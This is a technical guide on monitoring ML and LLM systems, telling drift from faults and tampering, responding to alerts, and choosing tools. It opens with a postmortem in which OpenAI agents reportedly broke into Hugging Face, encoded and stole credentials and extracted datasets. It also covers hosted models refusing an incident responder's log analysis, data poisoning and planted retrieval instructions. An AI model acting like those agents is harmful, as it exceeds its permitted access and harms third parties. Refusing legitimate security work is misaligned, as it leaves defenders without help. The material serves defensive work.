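To investigate, Hugging Face ran language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts, and that reconstructing all the actions by hand was impractical.

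The investigators also had some of the attacker's own logs, which most victims lack. According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they recovered these logs from an outside server the attacker had used. They matched them with Hugging Face's records from its data processors, API and affected pod. A company with only its own logs should expect a less complete reconstruction.

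The attacker had encoded the stolen secrets, so even with this evidence, a plain-text scan of the logs found only 25% of those that investigators recovered after decoding, according to noze. If Hugging Face had replaced only those credentials, the other known exposed secrets would have stayed valid. ZenML says it replaced all its tokens and credentials, including those for clusters that the attacker had not directly accessed.

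A model can also misread events, so people should check a random sample of its classifications. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. They should separately check every event the model used to decide whether an artifact had changed, because one mistake there could matter more than hundreds of mistakes among the failed attempts.

### Why hosted models refused to help

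Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading models behind commercial APIs, which meant sending them many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. The providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they can't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident. One practical way to test a model is to have it build a timeline from the logs of an old incident or a planned exercise, then compare the result with a timeline that people have already checked.

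Special access to a hosted model is another option. SC Media mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restrict access to the companies' most capable models for security work. An organisation would have to arrange access in advance, and its incident data would still go to an outside provider.

### What the audit found

| Area | Finding | Evidence or limit |
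|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and applications | No evidence of tampering | Hugging Face's review |
| Container images and published packages | Clean | Digests matched the expected values |
| Source code | No unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes | The attacker did have write access |
| Internal dataset database | Read but not changed | Network records ruled out bulk extraction |
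| Customer content | The attacker accessed five datasets | All appeared to contain material related to the test |
| Customer records | The attacker read data about search queries | Only operational metadata, according to Hugging Face |

The first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with public material and said that Hugging Face had verified its images and packages as clean. Hugging Face had not then finished checking whether the attack affected customer or partner data. The other findings in the table come from the later timeline, as noze and Schneier report it.

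The digest check is the strongest evidence that the published packages were unchanged, provided that the expected values came from a place the attacker could not write to. The source-code finding depends on how complete the review was, because the attacker had the access needed to make changes. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns against reading such findings too broadly. For instance, logs that show no bulk extraction don't prove that no data left the environment.

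Some data probably did leave. Help Net Security, citing a Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, reports that the agents extracted three partial datasets of test solutions. This is compatible with the timeline's figure of five, which is the number of datasets the attacker accessed, not the number it copied out.

Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but the published findings are its own. After the July report, noze considered independent forensic confirmation an open question. The August investigation by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents behaved and worked together. To confirm the findings about Hugging Face's artifacts, an outside examiner would need access to its logs and to digests recorded before the intrusion.

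## Deciding whether an alert means drift, a fault or tampering

An engineer who gets an alert from a drift monitor usually knows only that a number has changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the team can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the team needs to retrain the model. If a schema change has corrupted the data, the team has to repair the pipeline. The drift statistic could be the same in all three cases, so the team needs information from outside the model to tell the cases apart.

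### Questions to ask after an alarm

The early questions below are quick to answer and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the measurement sound?
2. Did any artifact, configuration or permission change?
3. Does the onset match a release, a data event or an unusual login?
4. Is the change abrupt or gradual, and is it confined to one server, customer or type of input?
5. Does the approved system give the same result on the saved inputs?

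The team can check the measurement by recomputing the metric from the raw logs with a separately written query. The alert may be caused by a renamed field, a batch that is too small, or a report that ran before the day's data was complete.

Teams often record changes but don't connect them to alerts. A practitioner in Leest and colleagues' focus groups said their company tracked versions but didn't automatically match them with shifts in the metrics. At the same company, a team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in data ingestion. Each alert should therefore come with a list of recent changes to artifacts, settings and permissions.

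A change made shortly before a symptom began is weak evidence that the change caused it. If a company makes 30 changes a day at random times, there is a 71% chance that at least one falls in the hour before any given moment. The change also has to affect a component that could produce the symptom, and reversing it in a test environment should remove the symptom. The team should use the detailed logs to find when the symptom began, because a daily test at 09:00 may be the first to detect a symptom that began at 02:00.

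The speed of a change is not a reliable way to tell drift from an attack. A unit error or a fraud wave can begin within minutes, and attackers can work slowly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes poisoning spread over many rounds of training so that the model shifts gradually. A problem discovered late may also have started suddenly. One team in the focus groups took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

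How widely the change spreads is often more informative. In another case from the focus groups, every customer group shifted at once, some with more false positives and others with more false negatives. This was an early sign of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system. But several faults can overlap and obscure the pattern, as Anthropic's three serving bugs did.

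To tell whether the system or its inputs changed, the team runs saved inputs from before and after the abnormal results began through both the approved system and the running one. If old inputs give abnormal results only on the running system, something in that system has changed. If new inputs give abnormal results on both, the cause is in the inputs. The team should save raw messages as well as finished features, because a replay that starts from finished features will miss any fault in the feature pipeline. A replay of an LLM application should use recorded tool results so that it doesn't trigger real actions, such as refunds. It should also repeat each request, because the answers vary.

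| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| One metric drops to zero | Renamed field, broken collector, blocked logging | Recount from raw logs and compare with the gateway's count |
| Sudden change on one server | Failed rollout, faulty hardware, altered file | Compare digests, then run the same inputs on another server |
| Sudden change for one merchant group | Wrong unit, failed join, targeted fraud | Compare raw messages with features, and call cardholders |
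| All customer groups change at once | Upstream outage, release, edited setting | Review the list of changes and replay old inputs |
| Gradual change over weeks | Natural drift, staged rollout, slow poisoning | Check release dates and trace new labels to their sources |
| Same scores, different decisions | Approved or unapproved threshold change | Compare the configuration digest and read the audit log |
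| More errors on unchanged inputs | Concept drift, faulty labels, false reports | Have staff check a random sample of labels |
| LLM answers change, but the company's own artifacts match | Provider update, different customer questions | Run canary prompts |
| Unusual tool calls after one passage is retrieved | Planted instruction, new product page | Check the passage's source and replay without it |

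### A flag rate that doubles overnight

Suppose the fraud model's flag rate rises from 2.8% to 5.6% at 02:00. A recount gives the same figure, and the number of payments is normal. The team replays last night's payments and those from the same night a week earlier, and calls 50 randomly chosen cardholders whose payments the system flagged. The table shows what the team would find if the cause were drift, a fault or tampering.

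| Evidence | Broken feed | Fraud wave | Altered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's payments, running system | 2.8% flagged | 2.8% flagged | 5.6% flagged |
| Last night's payments, approved system | 5.6% flagged | 5.6% flagged | 2.8% flagged |
| Where the rise occurs | One payment processor | One range of card numbers | All merchants and cards |
| Frauds among the 50 payments | About 7 | About 33 | About 8 |
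| Digests | All match | All match | Threshold file differs |

#### Broken feed

One processor handles 10% of payments. Its flag rate has risen from 2.8% to 31%, while the rate elsewhere is unchanged. Its median amount is also 100 times higher than the day before. When the team divides the processor's amounts by 100 and replays the payments again, the flag rate returns to 2.8%. The processor confirms that it released new software at 02:00 and changed the unit by mistake. The corrected replay shows that the unit change caused the extra flags, and the release record makes a fault much more likely than tampering.

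#### Fraud wave

If the model still catches 80% of fraud, a doubled flag rate means the fraud rate has risen from 1% to about 4.6%. The raw amounts are correct, and most of the flagged payments involve cards from one stolen batch. The phone calls are the decisive evidence, because an ordinary sample of 50 flagged payments would contain only about 14 frauds. The 50 calls take about four hours at five minutes each. The model is working as intended, so the company needs to block cards and add reviewers rather than retrain the model.

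#### Altered threshold

The logged scores have the same distribution as before, and 2.8% of payments still score above the approved threshold of 0.90. All the additional flags are on payments that scored below 0.90. The configuration digest doesn't match the approved one, and the audit log shows which account edited the file.

That evidence identifies the edit but not the reason for it. The team next looks for an approved change request and phones the account's owner rather than using the company's chat system, which an intruder might control. If the owner was making an approved change and typed the wrong number, the edit was a fault. If the owner denies making the edit and the login came from an unfamiliar address, the likely explanation is tampering by someone using a stolen credential.

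### Attributing a change to several causes

More than one cause can be present. Suppose the approved system flags 2.8% of last week's payments and 3.6% of last night's, while the running system flags 4.0% and 5.6%. The total rise is 2.8 percentage points. New inputs add 0.8 points on the approved system but 1.6 on the running one. A Shapley value averages a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could have been added:

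$$\phi_{\text{inputs}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(3.6-2.8)+(5.6-4.0)\bigr]=1.2$$

$$\phi_{\text{system}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(4.0-2.8)+(5.6-3.6)\bigr]=1.6$$

The new inputs therefore account for 1.2 points of the rise and the changed system for 1.6.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a drop in performance among changes in data quality, in particular features, and in the relation between features and labels. The method requires a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which others. It also requires labelled data from before and after the drop, so a fraud team could apply it only after labels arrive.

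*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in a model's performance into three parts: an increase in cases that were common in training but hard to predict, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training.

A change in how data is labeled can also cause a drop in measured performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model that outlines lesions in brain scans and performs worse at a new hospital. The hospital may have different scanners or patients, but its radiologists may also mark lesions differently. Similarly, a fraud model can appear to get worse because the company has changed its definition of fraud.

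*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) proposes using a map of the whole system to trace a shift. An investigator first finds the subsystem and team responsible, then the faulty component. If the shift was already present where data enters the pipeline, the investigator looks for an outside cause, such as a holiday or a service outage. The procedure can also end in "cannot determine", which discourages a team from labelling every unexplained change as drift. The paper illustrates the procedure with examples but leaves its evaluation to future work.

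In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Leest and colleagues also studied the related problem of estimating the damage, combining a simulated fault with a population change on labelled data. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, in points on a 100-point scale, when the fault was missing data.

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Reproducing both changes |
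|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Music-service customers | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Loan defaults | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes helped in the first two cases, but an error of nearly seven points is still large. The researchers also knew which faults they had added, whereas a real investigator wouldn't.

The same method can estimate which repair would help most. In a simulated 12-week deployment, a join with the customer profiles failed for many users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. Repairing a changed payment mapping would have helped more. In week 12, updating an old activity snapshot would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. Teams can use such estimates to decide which fault to repair first, but should repair a security problem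 even if it doesn't affect the model's score.

### Why most security alerts are false

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day, one of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it produces 0.99 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day, so about 1% of its alerts are true.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. Let $M$ be a malicious job, $H$ a harmless one and $A$ an alert:

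$$\frac{P(M|A)}{P(H|A)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(A|M)}{P(A|H)}=\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx\frac{1}{101}$$

The alert makes the odds 99 times higher, but they were very low to begin with. Overlooking those low starting odds is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. In this example, even perfect detection would barely change the odds, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the chance that an alert is true to about 9%.

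The workload can be impossible at larger scales. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets. The detector would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the organization would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. An analyst working at that pace would need more than eight hours a day to handle the alerts from the 10,000 jobs.

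Requiring two signals removes most false alerts. One team in the focus groups acted on a shift only when several signals moved together, such as a feature's missing-value rate and the model's predictions. In the table, each signal has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the two are independent among both malicious and harmless jobs.

| Rule | Malicious jobs caught if each signal catches 99% | Malicious jobs caught if each signal catches 70% | False alerts per day |
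|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 99% | 70% | 100 |
| Both signals | 98% | 49% | 1 |
| Either signal | 99.99% | 91% | 199 |

If the team alerts only when two very sensitive signals both fire, about half of the alerts are true, and the share of missed attacks rises only from 1% to 2%. The same rule misses more than half of attacks when the signals are less sensitive. It also produces more false alerts when the signals aren't independent. If 20% of the harmless jobs that trigger one signal also trigger the other, the team gets 20 false alerts a day instead of one. The team can page someone when both signals fire and review a random sample of the single-signal alerts the next day.

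Erbacher also recommends studying false alerts as carefully as true ones. If a nightly backup causes 60 of the 100 alerts, an exception for that job would remove most of the work. The exception should specify the job's image digest, command and service account, because an attacker could copy the job's name.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main risk | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
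| Wait | A small change with no unexplained edit or login | Harm continues if the team is wrong | Service owner, with a deadline |
| Roll back | A release or setting caused the problem | Bad data remains, or an old security flaw returns | On-call engineer, to an approved version only |
| Quarantine | One server, job, document or data batch is suspicious | Lost capacity or missing information | On-call engineer, with release by the security team |
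| Rotate credentials | Someone may have read or misused a key | Services that still need the old key fail | Security team |
| Retrain | The team has confirmed drift and checked the labels | The model learns from faulty or poisoned data | Model owner, after the data owner approves the data |

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns against both extremes: acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. A simple rule is to act when

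$$pL>c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the alert is true, $L$ the loss that acting now would prevent, and $c$ the cost of acting. Suppose stopping a job costs $200 and would prevent a loss of $10,000 if the job is malicious. A single signal with a 1% chance of being true justifies spending only $100, so the team should look for more evidence. Two signals with a 50% chance justify spending up to $5,000, so it should quarantine the job immediately. If the possible loss were $1 million, even the single signal would be enough.

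The team should isolate a compromised server before issuing new credentials, and should issue them from a clean machine. If an intruder still controls the server, they will steal any new credentials sent to it as well.

Leest and colleagues assign the data pipeline to data engineers, model serving to machine learning engineers, and the business rules that use predictions to business staff. The artifact inventory should name an owner and a deputy for each part. If there are signs of tampering, the security team should take over the investigation and tell the legal team, which can check for reporting deadlines. The person whose account made the change should give evidence but not lead the investigation. If nobody can explain a digest mismatch, the security team should keep the case open even after the metric returns to normal.

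### Why automatic retraining is risky

Some pipelines retrain a model whenever a drift monitor raises an alarm. If a fault caused the alarm, the model learns from faulty data. For example, a fraud model retrained on amounts mistakenly recorded in cents may learn that ordinary purchases cost thousands, and then be wrong again when someone repairs the feed.

Poisoned data is more dangerous. A criminal could submit false fraud reports and then make enough unusual payments to trigger the alarm, which would cause the pipeline to retrain on the false reports. If the pipeline also replaced the baseline, the monitor would treat the poisoned data as normal and the alarm would stop.

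Harmless events can also lead to performance problems. A practitioner in the focus groups described models that were retrained during a temporary event, adapted to it, and performed worse once it ended.

A drift alarm doesn't show whether new data is poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested models that learned continuously from data on networks of connected devices. In one run with added noise, only one of 24 drift alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. When the attack flipped labels, none did. On another model, the detector raised 13 alarms with no noise poisoning and 13 at each of two higher rates. Counting only alarms that coincide with an altered sample is strict, because a detector may need several errors before it reacts. At the highest rate of label flipping, two of the five models fell to about 6% accuracy despite training intended to make them resistant.

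Frequent retraining can work in some settings. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety rules. A detector retrained weekly on its own predictions was as accurate as one retrained on real labels. With monthly retraining, the self-trained detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while the version with real labels kept its original performance. Retraining only on the most uncertain cases did worse than training just once. The paper limits its main result to this setting, so it doesn't justify the same approach for customer-submitted fraud reports.

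In a safer pipeline, an alarm can start work on a new model but cannot release it. The pipeline keeps the new data separate until someone has checked its sources and labels. The team then compares the old and new models on recent cases that investigators labelled independently, and sends the new model through the normal approval process. The old model stays available in case the new one fails.

### Saving evidence before a rebuild

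A rebuild can destroy the evidence that explains the incident. Restarting a container usually erases its memory and any files it wrote to its temporary layer. A rollback can overwrite the altered threshold, and a storage cleanup can delete the only copy of a malicious package. The team should therefore preserve evidence in this order:

1. Cut the suspicious machine's network connections, but leave it running if that is safe.
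2. Copy its memory and list its running processes and connections.
3. Copy its disk, container layers, configuration and model files.
4. Export the relevant logs before they expire.
5. Hash every copy, and record who made it and when.

The company can restore the service during this work by starting clean replacements on other machines. If data is still leaving or the system is making harmful decisions, stopping the harm comes first, even if some evidence is lost. Automatic restarts are also a risk, because a cluster may replace an unhealthy container before anyone has examined it. For a hosted model, the evidence is mainly prompts, answers, timestamps and the provider's request identifiers.

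### Testing monitors with known faults

A team can find out whether its monitors and triage procedure work by adding known faults to a copy of the live traffic. The experiments by Leest and colleagues provide six useful data faults and suggest how severe to make them:

- Remove one field from half or all of the records.
- Make a join fail for 25% or 50% of the records.
- Serve an activity snapshot that is seven or 14 days too old.
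- Delay a stream of events by up to 10 or 20 minutes.
- Change the mapping or scale of one feature.
- Apply a changed version of several features to half of the records.

The team should also imitate tampering in a test environment, for example by editing a threshold without approval, adding a harmless, marked document to the retrieval index or blocking the logs. Some drills should combine two causes, such as a failed join and a real change in customers. Others should contain no fault, to measure how often the team wrongly diagnoses one.

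For each drill, the team records whether an alert fired, how long it took, who responded and whether they identified the right cause. The on-call engineer shouldn't know the cause in advance, but someone else has to be able to stop the drill. The team also needs to mark the injected records so that they stay out of future training data and baselines.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a detector is reliable. A detector that catches all 20 examples of a fault could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, and it would have to catch about 300 in a row to support a claim of 99%. Automated tests can replay that many faults overnight. Drills that involve people are more expensive, so the company might hold one each quarter to check that the right person gets the alert, can find the logs and has permission to act.

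## Choosing tools

No single product covers drift, faults and tampering. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists 60 monitoring tools: 22 open-source tools, 24 hosted services, four tools from cloud providers, four in-house tools and six research prototypes. The five broadest are commercial platforms (Arize AI, Coralogix, Dynatrace, New Relic and Superwise) that each cover four of the review's five layers of a production system. Verifying signatures and watching a cluster for intruders usually require separate tools.

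A team can start from the question it needs to answer:

- Has the data or the model's performance changed? Drift monitors and cloud monitors help here.
- How did the LLM application reach this answer? This requires a tracing tool.
- Is this the approved file, and can it run code? Verification tools and file scanners check this.
- What are the programs on these machines doing? Runtime detectors and log analysis show this.

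| Tool | Reads | Computes | Runs | Leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently | Tables and text | Drift, data quality, model metrics, grades of LLM answers | Python job, own server or hosted | Who changed the system |
| NannyML | Tables of features and predictions | Drift, and estimated performance before labels arrive | Python job or container | Text, images, most concept drift before labels |
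| Alibi Detect | Tables, text, images, time series | Drift, outliers, adversarial inputs | Python code | Reports and dashboards |
| whylogs | Tables | Compact statistical summaries of each column | Inside the data pipeline | Individual records |
| Great Expectations | Tables and databases | Pass or fail against written rules | Python job or hosted | Valid values with the wrong meaning |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Large tables | Schema, anomalies, drift between datasets | Python job, on one or many machines | Everything after data preparation |
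| SageMaker, Vertex AI and Azure monitors | Features and predictions | Drift and changes in each feature's influence | The provider's cloud | Unapproved changes to files and settings |
| Langfuse, Phoenix, MLflow, LangSmith | Traces | Cost, response time, grades of answers | Own server or hosted | Steps the application doesn't record |
| Cosign | Container images and other files | Signatures and their validity | Build system and cluster | Whether the signed content is safe |
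| OpenSSF model-signing | A model's folder | One signature for all its files | Build system and model server | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
| ModelScan | Model files | Known dangerous instructions | Command line or build system | Altered weights, unknown tricks |
| Falco, Tetragon | Activity in the Linux kernel | Matches with rules | Every machine in the cluster | Hosted models, wrong predictions |
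| Log-analysis system | Audit logs and alerts | Searches, and alerts that combine signals | Separate account | Anything no one logged |

### The state of the drift libraries

A tool's owner, licence and release date matter because the team may depend on it for years. The three best-known open-source drift libraries had diverged by the second half of 2026:

| Library | Owner | Licence | Latest release |
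|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently | Evidently AI | Apache 2.0 | 0.7.23, September 2026 |
| NannyML | Soda | Apache 2.0 | 0.13.1, July 2025 |
| Alibi Detect | Seldon | Business Source License 1.1 | 0.13.0, December 2025 |

Evidently AI's *Why Evidently?* describes the Evidently library as open source, with a paid platform built on it. The library's package page lists more than 100 built-in metrics, including over 20 drift tests and distances. It lists alerting and user management as extra features of the hosted service, so teams using the free version have to set up their own alerts.

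Many users run old versions of Evidently. Two releases from the 0.4 series made up 38% of downloads in spring 2026, according to pepy.tech's *evidently* page, so a team should check which version an online example was written for before copying it.

Soda, a data-quality company, announced its purchase of NannyML on 9 June 2025. *A New Chapter for Data Quality Starts Now*, by Elakhrass and Masschelein, gives that date as the start of Soda's launch week. In *Soda has acquired ML monitoring startup NannyML*, Masschelein, Soda's chief executive, promised that the open-source project would remain "open, maintained, and fully supported". dev.co dates the latest release to 12 July 2025, and NannyML's package page still showed that version in November 2026. A stable library can go 16 months without a release, but before relying on NannyML, the team should check that it works with current versions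 of Python and the team's other packages.

Alibi Detect's *v0.12.0 (2024-04-17)* (2024) records a change from the Apache licence to the Business Source License, which lets anyone read the code but restricts how they use it. Its developer, Seldon, requires a paid licence for production use and allows academic and other non-production use for free. According to pepy.tech's *alibi-detect*, 46% of recent downloads were of version 0.11.5, from before the change. A company that keeps an old version to avoid the new terms should read the licence file in the exact package it installs and expect no security fixes for that version.

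WhyLabs, the company that created whylogs, shut down its hosted service in 2025 and released the platform's code. A team that adopts whylogs now has to run its own storage and alerts. The data summaries that whylogs produces are still useful for very large datasets because several machines can each summarize part of the data and merge the results. The team also needs to save the inputs, because it can't replay them from summaries after an alert.

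### Why the default settings matter

*Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) describes the defaults in Evidently and NannyML. Evidently marks a column as drifted if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05 or if a distance exceeds 0.1. It raises an alarm for the whole dataset when more than half of the columns have drifted.

The fraud team should set separate alarms for the fields that matter most, such as the amount and the fraud score. A 5% test on every column produces the daily false alarms described earlier. The dataset alarm avoids them but would miss the fault in which amounts arrive in cents, because only the amount and a few features derived from it would change.

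NannyML divides the data into periods called chunks, ten by default. It compares each chunk with the reference data and raises an alarm when the result is more than three standard deviations from its average in the reference period. This threshold accounts for normal variation, but large seasonal swings in the reference period make it very wide.

### The 2024 comparison

Müller and colleagues tested the three libraries on two sets of building data. The first contained carbon dioxide, temperature and occupancy readings taken in one room every three minutes from March to July 2021. On 9 May, the ventilation switched from a constant rate to one that responded to air quality. The researchers judged from plots that carbon dioxide and temperature drifted after this date but occupancy did not.

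The second dataset recorded hourly heat consumption and outside temperature for a university building in Tampere, Finland. The researchers compared one year with the following two and judged that both variables had drifted. Average consumption rose from 106.5 to 111.7 kWh, and the average temperature fell from 6.24°C to 5.55°C.

| Library | Methods tried | Right on all three room variables | Right on both energy variables | Average time per method, energy data |
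|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently | 12 | 6 | 9 | 48 ms |
| NannyML | 4 | 2 | 2 | 58 ms |
| Alibi Detect | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9,220 ms |

On the energy data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave different results in different libraries. Evidently and Alibi Detect, which call the same function from a scientific Python library, found overwhelming evidence of drift. NannyML flagged none of its ten chunks, although it reported a gap of 0.44 between the distributions, more than ten times what an ordinary test would need for significance at that sample size. Its threshold was probably even higher, because each chunk covers about ten weeks and a winter chunk always looks very different from a full year.

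Müller and colleagues count NannyML's result as a miss, but an operator might prefer it to an alarm about a temperature difference of 0.7°C. The scoring also favours sensitive methods, because only one of the five variables was supposed to be stable. A program that always reported drift would have been right on both energy variables and two of the three room variables.

Alibi Detect was slow mainly because one of its methods trains a classifier. At nine seconds per method, it would still be fast enough for a nightly check. NannyML took about 20 times longer when it also produced its report, but that was still little more than a second per method.

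The researchers recommend checking the model's accuracy first, then using Evidently to confirm drift and NannyML to find when it happened. NannyML's timing was useful on the room data. The occupancy model's accuracy fell below 97% in the week of 9 June, when the carbon dioxide readings also triggered an alarm. A second carbon dioxide alarm two chunks later came with no loss of accuracy.

This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It covers old versions, two datasets and tests on single variables, and it neither tests NannyML's performance estimates nor gives a false-alarm rate. A team can learn more by running the candidate tools on its own past data and on the injected faults described earlier.

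### Cloud monitors

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor saves requests and predictions from a model's endpoint, then compares them with a baseline in scheduled jobs. It can also check for bias, and for accuracy if the customer supplies labels. Google's Vertex AI compares live features with the training data or with earlier live data. Azure Machine Learning monitors drift, data quality and performance in predictive models, and has metrics for generated text.

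A cloud provider's monitoring service is convenient for a company whose model already runs in that cloud, since there is little to install. But the monitor often shares an account with the model, so the team should send its alerts and logs to a separate account. Monitoring can also stop if the company moves the model to another provider, so the team should keep its baselines in a format other tools can read.

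### Tracing tools

Langfuse, Phoenix, MLflow and LangSmith all record the steps behind an LLM application's answers and can send samples to a grader, so ownership and terms are often what decide the choice:

- Langfuse has an open-source core under the MIT licence. The database company ClickHouse bought it in January 2026.
- Phoenix comes from Arize AI. Its Elastic License lets a company run it internally but not sell it as a hosted service.
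- MLflow is a Linux Foundation project under the Apache licence. It also serves as a model registry, which makes it easier to connect a trace to a model version.
- LangSmith is a commercial product from LangChain. Running it on the customer's own servers requires an enterprise contract.

Another option is Comet's Opik. According to *Opik* (Comet, updated July 2026), the software uses the Apache licence and customers can host the full platform themselves for free.

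Before choosing, the team should send a few real traces through each tool. The tool has to accept custom fields for the release identifier and digests, remove sensitive text before it leaves the application, and export complete traces. A tool that accepts OpenTelemetry data is easier to replace, because the application's instrumentation can stay the same.

### Verification and runtime tools

Cosign and the OpenSSF model-signing tool protect a service only if something runs them and acts on the result. The cluster's admission controller can do this for container images, and the model server's startup script can do it for weights. ModelScan, which looks for dangerous code in model files, belongs earlier, when someone first downloads a model. Palo Alto Networks bought ModelScan's developer, Protect AI, in 2025.

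Falco and Tetragon use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, to observe new processes, opened files and network connections. Falco sends alerts, while Tetragon can also stop a process. Both are Cloud Native Computing Foundation projects, Tetragon as part of Cilium. Cisco has owned Isovalent, Cilium's original developer, since 2024.

These tools work best on machines with predictable behaviour. The fraud model's server does the same few things all day, so a new shell or a connection to an unfamiliar host justifies an immediate alert. On a notebook server, where analysts constantly open shells and download packages, the same rule would produce mostly false alerts.

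Monitoring kernel activity doesn't reveal permission changes made through a cloud provider's website, so the team needs a log-analysis system to combine runtime alerts with audit logs from the cloud, the registry and source control.

### What practitioners use and lack

The October 2025 focus groups by Leest and colleagues suggest that many teams have basic tools but have not connected them. Four of the seven groups were at an early stage, with mostly manual processes and basic tracking that they rarely acted on. Only one had an established monitoring platform. Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or had built their own.

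Each type of product covers a different part of the system. Platforms such as Arize and Fiddler focus on the model's inputs and predictions, while Monte Carlo and Datadog track tables and data jobs. Great Expectations checks data against written rules. So when an alert fires, staff have to match records from the different tools by hand and call the teams that own the other parts.

In five of the seven sessions, participants had no systematic map of how data moved through their system. In the other two, software that schedules or defines data jobs, such as dbt and Luigi, produced the map automatically. One of these teams used it to find which filter had reduced its sample. Turning on this feature in software a company already has may help more than buying another drift monitor.

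In five sessions, participants also described relying on people's informal judgment to notice wrong outputs. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". The study recorded what participants reported and did not examine their dashboards or alerts, so it may miss some practices.

No monitoring product can show what would have happened if the company had not acted on a model's prediction. Two teams found out by not acting on predictions in a small share of cases. A fraud team doing this would let some flagged payments through. Participants in two other sessions said regulation or business risk ruled this out.

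### Vendors' claims

There is little independent evidence that the commercial tools detect problems reliably. The 2026 review includes 45 sources that present an approach or tool without a formal evaluation. Of these, 42 come from outside academic publishing, and most are product websites. Naveed and colleagues found the lack of formal evaluation especially common for generative AI. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion predictions, but these figures measure use, not detection or false-alarm rates.

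Sentry makes a more specific claim, that incident resolution is 20–30% faster, but the review classifies it as a production claim without a formal evaluation. SageMaker Model Monitor has better documentation, with an academic paper that reports its use in several industries. A buyer can ask any vendor for a trial on data with known faults and for the number of false alerts per week at a customer of similar size.

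### Auditing the monitoring tools

A monitoring tool holds data and credentials, so it belongs in the audit. A tracing platform stores customers' questions and may hold a key for the grading model. A drift job can read the payments table, and Falco and Tetragon have extensive rights on every machine. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with a compromised security scanner that could read publishing passwords.

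Each tool should have its own account with read-only access to the data it needs, and the grading model's key should have a spending limit. The free version of Evidently should be put behind the company's own login, because it lacks the user management that the hosted service adds.

The tools' packages need the same checks as other software. Evidently's September 2026 release has provenance attestations on PyPI, so a customer can check which publisher uploaded it. NannyML's latest release has none, so the customer has to rely on an approved digest and a review of the contents.

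### A set for a small team

Suppose a team of three runs one tabular model with 2,000 predictions a day and one LLM application with 500 requests a day on a hosted API. It could use the following:

- Every batch: Great Expectations, or a short script, checks the schema, missing values and allowed ranges.
- Every hour: a script sends border inputs to the hosted model, if the model supports them.
- Every day: Evidently compares the features and scores with a fixed baseline and a recent window, and a script sends an alert if a chosen condition fails.
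- Every day: the team sends 200 canary prompts through the application and grades a sample of live answers. Langfuse, Phoenix or Opik stores the traces.
- Every day and at every release: a script compares the running digests with the approved list.
- Every week: someone compares the number of traces with the provider's bill. If labels arrive late, NannyML estimates the model's performance.

The team can leave out Falco and Tetragon if a cloud provider manages its machines, but should turn on the provider's audit log and alerts for new administrator rights.

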